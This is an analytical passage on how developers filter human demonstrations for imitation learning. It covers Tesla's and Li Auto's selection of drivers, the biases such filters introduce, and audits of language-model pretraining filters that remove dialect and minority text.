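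Failures need more care than recoveries, because a policy that imitates a failed attempt learns to fail. *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) warns that adding failures can destabilize training, but found that selected failures that complement the successes improve performance. *RePO-VLA* (2026) begins by cutting each recording at the mistake and training only on the correction that follows, so the policy learns how to pick up a dropped object but not how to drop it. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) imitated only successful runs and used collisions only to estimate which situations are dangerous. The robot collided less and completed its tasks as often as before.

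A developer who filters automatically can do something similar by labeling recoveries before scoring the demonstrations and exempting them from deletion. It also helps to compare the filtered policy with policies trained on the full dataset and on a random subset, as recommended for setting a cut-off. If the filtered policy beats neither, filtering has reduced the amount of data without improving the policy.

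## Selecting drivers whose driving a car will copy

Carmakers have far more demonstrations than robotics researchers because their customers' cars record ordinary driving. But crashes, the failure carmakers most want to prevent, hardly ever appear in any one driver's recordings, so they have to use other signs to choose which drivers to copy.

### Why carmakers don't select on crashes

In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles of driving. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would need about 7,700 years to cover that distance. A group of 800,000 such drivers would be involved in about 100 deaths a year, so a filter that removed every driver involved in one would barely change the data.

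Minor accidents are more common, but still too rare to rank individual drivers. Lang Xianpeng, who runs autonomous driving at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, says its owners average one accident per 600,000 kilometers, according to 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches*. For someone who drives 13,000 miles a year, that is one accident every 29 years. Suppose half of the drivers are twice as likely to have an accident as the other half, and a developer keeps only the drivers who had no accident in the past year. The safer half's share of the data rises from 50% to 50.6%. Requiring ten years without an accident raises it only to 56%.

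Carmakers choose which drivers to copy by looking at everyday events, such as sharp braking, or by asking people to judge recorded driving. Both are proxies for safety. A company can check how well a proxy predicts crashes only across a whole fleet, because no single driver has enough crashes.

### Tesla's five-star driver

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. Until 2023 it chose the car's path mostly by rules engineers had written. Walter Isaacson describes the move to imitation in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023), in a passage Greenspun quotes on his blog. Tesla collected video from customers' cars, and human graders assessed how well each driver had handled the situation. Musk told the graders to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained its network on the videos that showed this. When Isaacson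 asked whether the result would drive only as well as an average person, the engineer Dhaval Shroff answered that Tesla used human data only where the human had handled the situation well.

The amount of data also mattered, because the network did not work well until it had trained on a million clips, and it became really good after a million and a half. If graders spent 30 seconds on each clip and approved one in ten, finding 1.5 million good clips would take about 60 people a year. Needing this much data is a reason to avoid a very strict cut-off.

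Musk's phrase leaves most of the judgment to the graders, so we can only infer which driving it rewards. Uber passengers notice a smooth ride, a confident driver and an early arrival. They are less likely to notice that the driver passed a cyclist too closely, and the cyclist can't rate the driver. A passenger in a hurry may not mind a rolling stop, or driving 10 miles per hour over the limit when everyone else is doing the same. Five stars is also the usual rating on many platforms, as it was in the home-services study, so a grader could take the phrase to mean either excellent driving or driving that nobody would complain about.

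Tesla graded situations rather than people, so a mediocre driver's good moments could enter the data. But a grader who sees only a few seconds of video can't easily tell skill from luck. Hard situations probably also passed less often than easy ones, since fewer people handle them well. If so, the filter would remove more of the scenes where the car most needs an example, just as keeping only surviving patients removes more of the severe cases.

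### Li Auto's three percent

Li Auto described a stricter rule in a 2024 interview, published in English as KrASIA's *Why Li Auto is revving up its smart driving efforts, chasing Tesla*. Lang said the company had defined a high-quality driver using subjective evaluations by its product and vehicle-performance teams. Even highly skilled drivers were not ideal if they frequently accelerated or braked sharply, swerved, or triggered automatic emergency braking. Only 3% of 800,000 owners, about 24,000 people, qualified. Their driving, together with data Li Auto had already collected, yielded millions of clips, each several seconds long. *Li Auto wants to arm wrestle with Tesla* (Chai, 2024) quotes Lang from another interview that year as saying the company only needed to tell the model to drive like an "experienced driver".

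There is a good argument for choosing drivers who seldom brake hard. Drivers who look far ahead see a queue forming and lift off the accelerator early, so they rarely need to brake hard. Frequent emergency braking often means that the driver wasn't paying attention. Judging a driver over many trips also depends less on luck than judging a single clip.

But sharp braking also depends on where people drive. In an invented example, half of the owners drive mostly on open roads and average 5 sharp-braking events a month. The other half are equally skilled but average 7 because they drive in a crowded city, where pedestrians and scooters cut in front of them. Each person's monthly count varies by chance, following a Poisson distribution. If the company keeps owners with at most one event in a month, it keeps 4.0% of the open-road drivers and 0.7% of the city drivers. That is 2.4% overall, close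 to Li Auto's figure, and 85% of the chosen drivers drive mostly on open roads. Li Auto may have adjusted for this by comparing drivers on similar roads, but Lang's description doesn't mention it.

The rule would probably also leave few examples of necessary hard braking. A driver who qualifies may still brake hard when a child runs into the road, but drivers who often meet such emergencies are less likely to qualify. The policy might learn to drive smoothly where that is easy and have little to imitate elsewhere.

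In July 2025, Lang told reporters that human driving data mostly covers daylight, clear weather and ordinary commuting, while dangerous situations are scarce and hard to collect. He did not attribute this shortage to the filter. Unfiltered data would have it too, but a preference for uneventful drivers would make it worse.

### Tesla's Safety Score

Tesla has published an example of a formula that ties such events to crashes. Its Safety Score, which it introduced in 2021, rated customers from 0 to 100. The first version counted collision warnings, hard braking, sharp turns, following too closely, and occasions when the car switched off Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, because the driver had ignored its warnings. Tesla fitted the weights to data from its fleet. If $F$ is the predicted number of collisions per million miles, then

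$$\text{score} = 115.38 - 22.53\,F.$$

A driver with no events had an $F$ of 0.683 and a score of 100. Tesla defined hard braking as slowing by more than 0.3 g, or about 6.7 miles per hour each second, and measured it as a share of all braking above 0.1 g. Each percentage point of hard braking multiplied $F$ by 1.127.

| Share of braking that is hard | Score with no other events |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
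| 1% | 98.0 |
| 2% | 95.8 |
| 5% | 87.4 |

If a driver brakes for 200 seconds in total, including a two-second emergency stop for a child, that stop makes up 1% of the braking and lowers the driver's score by two points. Tesla required a perfect score when it first offered FSD to a wider group of customers in October 2021, so a correct emergency stop could delay someone's access.

Some drivers soon reported on social media that they were going through late yellow lights or rolling through stop signs to keep hard braking from lowering their scores. The formula had no term for traffic lights, stop signs or speed limits, although a later version penalized speeds above 85 miles per hour. Hard braking may well have predicted crashes among people who didn't know about the score, but once people had a reason to avoid it, some did so in ways that made crashes more likely.

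Tesla used its Safety Score to control access to software and help set insurance prices, but it is not known to have used the score to select training data. Drivers would game such a score less if they didn't know a developer was using it as a filter, but the filter would still favor someone who habitually runs yellow lights over someone who brakes for them.

### What the companies now say about their training

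In *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, Tesla still says that its neural network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". It also describes a program called Golden Manual, in which trained operators drive cars by hand to record high-quality examples. These operators have driven about 1.95 million miles in Europe.

A company can tell hired demonstrators how to drive, which it can't do with customers. Tesla can instruct its operators to stop fully at every stop sign and check that they do. But there are few operators, they know the car is recording them, and they drive far less than the public. Owners of Teslas with active safety features drove about 25 billion miles by hand in North America in 2025, nearly 13,000 times as much as the operators.

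The operators had no collisions in 1.95 million miles, but that record is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as one collision per 650,000 miles.

Tesla has also explained why it prefers learning from people to writing rules. Human values are very hard to write down as a formula, and the real world is full of "tiny trolley problems", according to *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, notes in Chinese on a 2025 talk by Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy. For example, a driver may have to weigh the small harm of straddling a puddle against that of drifting toward the oncoming lane. With imitation, engineers don't have to assign numbers to the two harms, but the graders and the people who instruct the operators still have to decide which drivers weighed them well.

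Li Auto has changed both its target and its method. At a launch event in July 2025, its chief executive, Li Xiang, said that aiming for a "veteran driver" had been a problem because such a person may drive in a way that is comfortable for themselves but not for their passengers. The new target was a chauffeur for state guests. Lang ranked safety first, comfort second and efficiency third. The choice of which driver to copy depends heavily on whose comfort the company considers, and both standards concern people inside the car.

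Lang also said that imitation has limits, and that Li Auto was turning to synthetic data and reinforcement learning in simulation. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, a project by Lu, Huang and colleagues from Li Auto and two universities, points out that a log shows what one driver did, which may not be the only safe action or the best one. They train a policy to find paths that raters prefer to the recorded one. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in March that the company's newest driving model, MindVLA-o1, uses closed-loop reinforcement learning, in which the model's actions determine what happens next.

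Human recordings are still important, though. In December 2025 Lang called large-scale real-world data the decisive factor, according to Pandaily's *Li Auto SVP Responds to Unitree Founder's Criticism of VLA Model* (2025). The 3% rule is therefore best read as describing Li Auto's training in 2024, and it is unclear how much the company still relies on it.

### Rolling stops

The best-known case of Teslas rolling through stop signs came from a function that engineers deliberately designed, not from imitating the many people who do the same. In January 2022 Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles because FSD could pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the US road safety regulator, says the function worked only if the driver had enabled it, the car saw no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby,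 visibility was good, and every road at the intersection had a limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Tesla had released it in October 2020, before its planner learned from graded videos. The company knew of no crashes or injuries related to it.

Claims Journal (2022) quotes Musk as saying that "there were no safety issues", because the car slowed to about 2 miles per hour and continued only if the view was clear. In *NHTSA forces Tesla to turn off rolling stop option in FSD prototype*, Brad Templeton (brad, 2022), who writes about self-driving cars, also defended the function. He noted that many countries with better safety records than the United States use roundabouts and yield signs instead of stop signs, and that a car at this speed can stop within 1.1 feet.

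That distance is correct for full braking on a dry road with no delay. A half-second delay adds about 4 feet. Drivers and pedestrians at a roundabout expect cars to keep rolling, whereas a pedestrian at a stop sign may step out expecting the car to stop. A commenter on Templeton's post quoted safety researcher Philip Koopman's objection that the software was breaking the law on the driver's behalf without asking each time.

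A second recall, in February 2023, covered 362,758 vehicles. Fortune (2023) reported that FSD could fail to stop completely, go straight from a turn-only lane and break speed limits. This recall also came before Tesla released FSD V12, its imitation-trained version, to customers.

Imitation raised the problem of rolling stops again. When Musk demonstrated Tesla's FSD V12 in August 2023, the car slowed at a stop sign, rolled over the painted line and continued. Kothari (2023) reported in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* that, according to Elluswamy, only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

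The 0.5% figure is ambiguous. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* describes it as the share of drivers who stop completely at *all* stop signs. If every driver stopped fully 95% of the time, only 0.5% would have a perfect record after about 100 signs. The data could therefore contain plenty of full stops on this reading, whereas it would contain hardly any on Kothari's.

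Stop signs remain one of the weaker categories in Tesla's tests. On fixed routes in six European cities, FSD passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or 92.9%, compared with 99.2% at intersections generally. A failure means the safety driver took over, so we can't tell from this figure how many of the 191 failures were rolling stops or whether human habits caused them.

### Speeding and the data that got priority

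Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla data labelers and a former self-driving engineer for an investigation published in May 2026. Five of the labelers said clips of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated the speeding as a low priority. One said cars often exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced an aggressive setting called "Mad Max". Another described a car going 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its questions.

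These accounts describe how the software drove, so they don't establish which human drivers it had learned from. It could have sped because graders overlooked speeding, or because of a deliberate setting like Mad Max. The accounts do suggest that staff noticed the speeding and chose to work on other problems. If graders had the same priorities when choosing clips, speeding drivers' clips would have passed as often as other drivers'.

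Tesla has asked European regulators to let FSD match surrounding traffic even when that means exceeding the speed limit the car has detected. It argues that the car sometimes gets the limit wrong and that driving much more slowly than everyone else is risky. To support this, Tesla examined 708 randomly selected moments when test cars in Europe were above the detected limit with other vehicles nearby. Excluding low speeds left 680. In 98% of these, the car was going no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic, and it was never going faster than the fastest vehicle.

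The sample supports a narrower conclusion than Tesla draws. Every moment in it includes at least one other vehicle traveling in the same direction, so it leaves out empty roads. A car that is following another can't go faster than it for long, so a result close to 98% would be unsurprising even for a system that tends to speed. The selection criteria also don't separate limits the car misread from limits it read correctly and exceeded. A regulator might accept the argument about misread signs but reject the one about keeping up with people who are speeding.

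Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself and influencers* summarizes a Business Insider investigation based on accounts from more than a dozen current and former Tesla employees. They said that annotators examined clips from Musk's cars with particular care, and that data from "VIP" drivers, including YouTubers, sometimes went into priority queues. Some employees defended this, saying those drivers pushed the software to its limits.

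Much of the work on the prioritized drivers' clips may have consisted of labeling roads or fixing the software's errors, rather than copying how those drivers drove. But the priority would still give extra weight to routes based on who drove them rather than how well they drove, so FSD would improve most where its best-known users would see it.

Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features, depending on the type of road. But a human supervises FSD and decides when to use it, and Tesla acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for weather, traffic density or time of day. Even if FSD caused the whole reduction, the figures wouldn't show how much of it came from choosing good drivers to imitate.

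### Mobileye's objection to imitation

*Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a presentation by Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, argues that imitation inherently favors "common & incorrect" behavior over "rare & correct", because it learns to predict what a human would do. Its examples are rolling stops, cutting into a line of cars, and reckless driving. Mobileye makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems and sells a rival to Tesla's approach, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

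The objection is correct for unfiltered data, since even a perfect clone rolls through stop signs as often as its demonstrators do. A policy that always takes the most probable action does worse: if 80% of drivers roll through a sign, the policy rolls through it every time.

Tesla can answer that it doesn't train on unfiltered data. Grading can make a rare behavior common, but only if graders strongly prefer it, because a filter multiplies the odds of a behavior by the ratio of the pass rates. If full stops really make up 0.5% of the recordings, graders have to pass them at 199 times the rate of rolling stops for them to make up half of the kept data. For 95%, the ratio is about 3,800. A grader who thinks about Uber passengers has no obvious reason to prefer full stops, and without that preference they stay at 0.5%. Someone has to decide that full stops matter, and then select or reweight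 for them specifically. Musk's account of training V12 to obey stop signs fits this.

Reinforcement learning is the other reply. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz themselves point out that developers of language models use rewards to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Waymo researchers reported in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) that adding simple rewards to imitation reduced failures by more than 38% in the most challenging scenarios. *RAD*, by Gao, Chen and colleagues, argues that a policy has to practice in an interactive environment to overcome two faults of pure imitation. An imitator never trains on the situations its own actions lead to, and it can mistake something that accompanies an action for the reason behind it. In *World Engine* (2026), a study with Huawei, Li, Chen and colleagues cut collisions in an industrial simulator by 45.5% through further training of this kind.

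*World Engine* also reports about 200 kilometers of real driving without a human takeover. This is weaker evidence, because a system that averages a takeover about every 200 kilometers, as Li Auto's 2025 system did, would complete such a drive without a takeover 37% of the time.

These results show that imitation doesn't have to be the last stage of training. Someone still has to define correct driving, because a reward that omits stop signs won't teach a car to stop at them. The same applies to Mobileye's alternative, which checks the car's plans against formulas for safe driving that its engineers wrote. One advantage of these formulas is that outsiders can read them and object, which is much harder when the standard exists only in the judgment of several hundred graders.

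### Choosing scenes by difficulty

The same two Mobileye executives have a separate argument about rare situations. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, they consider a situation that appears with probability $p$ at each of $T$ training steps. What the network learns from it accumulates in proportion to $pT$. Meanwhile, common situations often allow several good actions, and the recordings show one or another at random. This pushes the network back and forth, and the random pushes add up to about $\sqrt{T/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the input. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

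$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td}.$$

If a situation becomes half as common, a developer needs four times as much training to keep this ratio constant. The result comes from a simplified network, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that it doesn't rule out learning to drive end to end. It suggests that filtering drivers can hurt training if it removes rare situations, and that removing easy scenes can help. If a developer discards nine tenths of the data but keeps every example of a rare situation, $p$ becomes ten times as large and one pass through the data a tenth as long. The ratio then rises by a factor of about 3.2.

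In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022), Waymo researchers Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues used data from Waymo's fleet to train a model that predicts how difficult a driving situation is, then used its predictions to choose training scenes for a planner that learns by imitation. Compared with training on the full dataset, concentrating on difficult scenes reduced collisions by 15% and improved route-following by 14% in closed-loop tests, while using only 10% of the data. More data alone didn't help much, since a planner trained on a 10% subset could do as well as one trained on the full dataset.

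This kind of filter selects clips by situation, regardless of how well the person drove, so it can keep bad driving in difficult scenes. An event filter can instead remove good driving from those scenes. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 clips, 1,000 show a real emergency, and 800 of those drivers correctly brake hard. In the other 99,000 clips, 2% of drivers brake hard for no good reason. Deleting every clip with hard braking removes these 1,980 bad examples, but also all 800 good ones. No driver brakes hard in the 200 emergency clips that remain, so a policy that imitates them perfectly will never brake hard in an emergency.

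Li Auto's rule is milder than this. It screened out drivers who often brake sharply, but it could keep an occasional emergency stop by a driver who qualified. A developer can avoid the problem more directly by first selecting the scenes, including all 1,000 emergencies, and then comparing drivers only with others who faced a similar scene. Hard braking then counts in a driver's favor when a child runs into the road and against them when the road is empty.

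## Checking which people the filter removed

A filter that discards driving clips with hard braking can also remove people who stopped for a child. A developer can detect this by comparing the kept demonstrations with the discarded ones, but not by looking at the kept ones alone. The comparison mostly involves counting, if the developer has stored the discarded data and its scores.

### A retention-rate audit

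1. Before filtering, label every demonstration with the demonstrator's group, the situation and any behavior that might matter. A group can be an age range, a region or a level of experience.
2. Compute the retention rate for each label and for combinations of labels, such as older drivers at pedestrian crossings.
3. Divide each rate by the overall rate. By the retention identity, a result of 0.5 means that the label is half as common in the kept data as it was before.
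4. Watch or read a random sample of the discarded demonstrations, with extra ones from any label that has a low rate. Fifty are enough to expose a common mistake. If one discarded demonstration in ten is good, the chance that a sample of 50 includes none of them is 0.5%.
5. Decide whether each gap is wanted, and write down the reason.

Suppose a company has 1,000 driving clips, half from older drivers and half from younger ones. In 100 clips from each group, a pedestrian is standing near a crossing, and the driver either waits or drives on. The table shows how many clips pass the filter.

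| Clips | Older drivers | Younger drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Open road | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |
| Crossing, driver waits | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Crossing, driver goes on | 14 of 20 (70%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| All crossings | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| All clips | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |

The filter keeps 60% of each group's clips overall, so a developer who looked only at the bottom row would find nothing wrong. But at crossings, it keeps older drivers' clips half as often as younger drivers'. This is because older drivers wait more often and, as the rows for each behavior show, the filter keeps only 20% of the clips in which the driver waits, whatever the driver's age. Drivers waited in half of the original crossing clips but in only 22% of the kept ones, so a perfect clone would wait 22% of the time.

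To find out whether this is a mistake, the developer has to watch some of the 80 discarded clips in which the driver waited, because the counts aren't enough. If most of the pedestrians were about to step into the road, the rating is wrong. If most were chatting with their backs to the traffic, the company may be happy to lose those clips.

Some gaps are due to chance. With 100 clips per group, the difference between 30% and 60% is more than four times its standard error, but with 10 clips per group it would be about 1.4 times, which is weak evidence. Audits also involve many comparisons, and a developer who tests 100 differences at the usual 5% level should expect about five false alarms, so it is worth checking a surprising gap on new data before acting on it.

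### Selecting text by votes

The best evidence on who gets filtered out comes from the text used to train language models. A language model imitates the people who wrote its training text, and developers discard most of the text they collect. Several of their filters are public or easy to rebuild, so outsiders can run them on text whose origins they know something about.

An early filter used votes. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that GPT-2 learned from 8 million web pages linked from the discussion site Reddit. Each link needed at least 3 karma, a score based on users' votes. OpenAI took this as a sign that people had found the page interesting, "whether educational or funny".

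Although the three-karma cut-off was low, it excluded every page that nobody had posted on Reddit, however good the page was. The people who posted links therefore did much of the selecting. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) cite survey figures from 2016 in which 71% of Reddit users were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. They also examined OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's dataset, and found that 1% of its websites supplied 75% of its documents, with the BBC and the *Guardian* supplying the most.

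Votes still influence which training text is selected, though less directly. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a classifier that learned to tell 200,000 examples of good text from 200,000 ordinary web pages. Half of the good examples came from a set of instructions and answers for AI assistants. The other half were questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, each with its top-voted answer. Developers then keep the web pages that most resemble the good examples, typically the top 10%.

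The classifier seems to have learned the format of those examples as well as their quality. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that raise its score most, including "Why", "Answer:" and "Question:". *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) trained a classifier on the same sources and read the texts at both extremes. Many that scored 0% were well written and informative, and many that scored 100% were nonsense. The original classifier is still a standard baseline, used for example in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

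### School newspapers, personal websites and a list of banned words

OpenAI filtered web pages for GPT-3 with a classifier that compared them with Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had voted for. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier and scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. They knew where the schools were, so they could compare each school's average score with census data for its area.

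Articles from larger schools in richer, more educated and more urban places scored higher. Each effect was small after controlling for the others. A doubling of local home values went with one extra percentage point, and so did a 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees. Schools in fully urban counties scored about 7 points above those in fully rural ones. But added together, these estimates imply that a school in an urban area where 60% of adults have degrees and homes cost $800,000 would score about 12 points above a school of the same size in a rural area where 20% have degrees and homes cost $100,000. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

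Subject matter had a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces, articles about the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. So a student who writes about the cafeteria in the first person is likely to score badly wherever the school is.

For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, extracted the creators' self-described interests, occupations and locations, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. With the rebuilt GPT-3 classifier, cutting the lowest-scoring 10% of pages removed 33% of home inspectors' pages, while keeping only the top 10% retained 38% of news correspondents' pages. The classifier's examples of good text include a lot of news and presumably little about home inspection.

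Lucy and colleagues did not find some of the gaps they expected. Pages by individuals usually survived more often than pages by organizations, and a country's wealth was not significantly related to its pages' scores. Location mattered most for the filters that check whether a page is in English. One of these was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Part of this gap comes from subject matter, since 29% of the Eastern Asian websites belonged to a low-scoring group about equipment. But Asian pages still had the lowest scores after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic, partly because some included paragraphs in a second language.

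C4, a large public dataset, was built with a blunter filter that deleted every page containing any word on a list of mostly sexual and offensive terms. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) used software to guess each page's dialect, then compared the pages before and after filtering. The filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

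They also studied 100,000 of the deleted pages, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered science, medicine and law. They then read a sample of deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual. So the list removed many harmless pages, although most pages in that sample were the kind its makers wanted to remove.

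An audit of one filter can miss a shortage that existed before the filter ran. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, counted documents in African American English in C4 with and without the word list. These documents made up 0.11% of the data without it and about 0.08% with it. The word list reduced their share, but most of the shortage already existed. Few such pages may have been online, and C4's makers had dropped every page that a language detector scored as less than 99% likely to be English.

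### Filters in current use

Many developers now ask a language model to grade a sample of pages for educational value, then train a small classifier to predict the grades. The best-known result is FineWeb-Edu, a subset of the FineWeb web dataset. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model that uses FineWeb-Edu, reports that the classifier was trained on 450,000 grades between 0 and 5, and that a cut-off of 3 removed about 92% of the data.

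Deas and colleagues found African American English in about 0.03% of FineWeb's documents and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's. By the retention identity, the filter kept these documents at roughly one thirtieth of the average rate. The ratio is approximate because the FineWeb figure comes from a sample and the software that identifies the dialect makes many mistakes. Three native speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the C4 texts the software had selected, some of which were lists of rappers' names.

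In a separate test, Deas and colleagues ran 16 recent filters on equal numbers of web pages in African American English and White Mainstream English. Thirteen gave the mainstream pages higher scores. Two of the other three were trained with Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little African American English. A developer should therefore audit a filter instead of guessing its effects from its design.

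Developers may also combine filters that have opposite gaps. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on web text that mentions people with known genders and origins. C4's word list removed 2.3% of the mentions of Western men and 4.2% of those of Western women, while a classifier trained on Wikipedia removed 15.1% of the mentions of the men and 12.7% of those of the women. If the two filters acted independently, using both would keep 83% of the mentions of the men and 84% of those of the women. A developer who audited only the final dataset would see almost no gap, although each filter had removed different kinds of text about each group. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 reports on language models and found that recent ones seldom describe their filters in enough detail for outsiders to run such a test.

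Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) report in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* that C4's word list flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates cover only sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged, so we can infer little from them about ordinary text. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and wanted to keep 88.5% of the ones the filters had flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the students would probably have agreed with the filters more often on a random sample.

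### What the gaps do to a trained model

A gap in retention can lead to three harms. The policy may copy a group's behavior less, work less well for members of the group, or lose a value that was common among them.

Nearly all of these studies bear on how much the policy copies each group. They measured scores or removal rates and didn't train a model on the filtered text, but applying their results to a policy's behavior requires only a small inference.

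A model that rarely imitates a group may still work well for it, because understanding people requires less data than imitating them. A model might see enough African American English to understand it but almost never write it. Dodge and colleagues state that removing the text will make models perform poorly for minorities, but they did not test this.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) checked whose text was affected by toxicity filtering in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained a language model on C4 and then on three filtered versions, which kept the 85%, 57% and 22% of documents least likely to be toxic. With the strictest filter, the chance that a toxic prompt led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 87% to 41%. But the models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, especially text by and about marginalized groups. *Detoxifying Language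 Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found a similar pattern with other methods, including extra training on nontoxic text. Both studies tested filters for toxicity, so the size of the effect may be different for filters that select educational or well-written pages.

No study here measured the loss of a value. The closest evidence comes from the two linguistics students, who wanted to keep 54 sentences because the sentences expressed political viewpoints. This suggests what a filter might remove, but it doesn't show that a model trained without those sentences would treat politics differently.

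Comparing groups is also a poor way to look for lost values. If older and younger drivers waited at crossings equally often, the filter in the example would remove just as much waiting without creating a gap between the age groups. The developer would find the problem only by labeling whether drivers waited.

### When a gap reflects quality

A filter is supposed to keep some people's work more often than others'. If experienced operators guide a robot better than beginners do, a filter that keeps both groups' work at equal rates has failed. Some differences in retention rates for text may have the same explanation. The native speakers who helped Deas and colleagues judged 29% of the African American English texts that passed C4's word list inappropriate for a model to write, and the share was higher without the list. They often disagreed about individual texts. Quality filters can also improve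 models. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compared two classifiers for Arabic web text, and the one that selected educational pages produced the most accurate model, although it kept about a fifth less text than the other.

Better average performance doesn't justify every gap, because a filter can improve performance by removing spam even if removing first-person writing doesn't help. The developer needs a measure of quality that the filter didn't use. Gururangan and colleagues checked their rebuilt GPT-3 classifier against several such measures. It gave similar scores to articles from reliable and unreliable news sources. Its scores for 12,100 essays from an English exam had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades, which therefore explain less than 2% of the variation in the scores. The scores depended far more on the essay question, and essays about advertising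 scored highest.

Another test is to change a document's style but not its content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted pages to look like Wikipedia articles. This changed the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision from reject to accept on about 7% of them, so for at least those pages the decision depended on presentation.

The value of a filter can also depend on the model. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared FineWeb-Edu with RefinedWeb, a dataset with no educational filter, on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy by 5.0 points for a model with 240 million parameters and lowered it by 4.4 points for one with a billion. A developer therefore couldn't use the smaller model's results to justify a gap for the larger one.

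For demonstrations other than text, reviewers can also compare groups by looking at clips near the cut-off. In a driving dataset, for example, if reviewers who can't see the scores consistently prefer older drivers' rejected clips to younger drivers' accepted ones, the rating undervalues something older drivers do.

### Changing what the filter keeps

The most direct remedy for an unwanted gap is to correct the rating. When that isn't possible, the developer can change the mix of kept demonstrations. A *quota* fixes how many come from each group, and *reweighting* makes some count more in training. The developer can also set a separate cut-off for each group or train several policies. These remedies affect the crossing clips, where drivers originally waited half the time, in quite different ways.

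| Remedy | Clips used | How often a perfect clone waits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 22% |
| Quota of 30 kept clips per age group | 60 | 30% |
| Weighting both age groups equally | 90 | 30% |
| Lower cut-off for older drivers, so that 60 of their clips pass | 120 | 37% to 42% |
| Weighting waiting and driving on equally | 90 | 50% |
| A separate policy for each age group | 30 and 60 | 53% (older), 7% (younger) |

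A quota restores the number of older drivers but little of their waiting, because it draws on clips that already passed the filter. Older drivers waited in 80% of their original crossing clips but only 53% of the kept ones. The company's dataset would have equal numbers of older and younger drivers, but the older drivers in it would be those who drive most like younger people.

The same thing could happen with text. The native speakers judged that 51% of the texts in the filtered C4 with features of African American English were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies imitating the dialect on social media. Giving more weight to all the texts with these features would raise the dialect's share of the data but also teach the model a caricature of it.

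Lowering the cut-off for older drivers works better because it recovers clips that the filter had discarded. Developers of language models do something similar by topic. For each topic, *Olmo 3* (2025) discards the lowest-scoring 40% of the text and repeats the best text up to seven times. A page about home inspection is then ranked against other pages about homes instead of against the news. But one quality score still ranks the pages within each topic, so any preference for a certain style remains. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) went further and trained a new classifier on 110,000 Portuguese documents, because FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which was trained only on English, performed poorly on Portuguese text.

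Weighting by behavior restores the original rate of waiting exactly, but 20 clips must then represent 100. Because the weights are uneven, the 90 clips are statistically equivalent to about 62 equally weighted clips. If the 20 clips show only the shortest waits, the policy will wait often but too briefly. Weighting also cannot restore a behavior that the filter removed completely.

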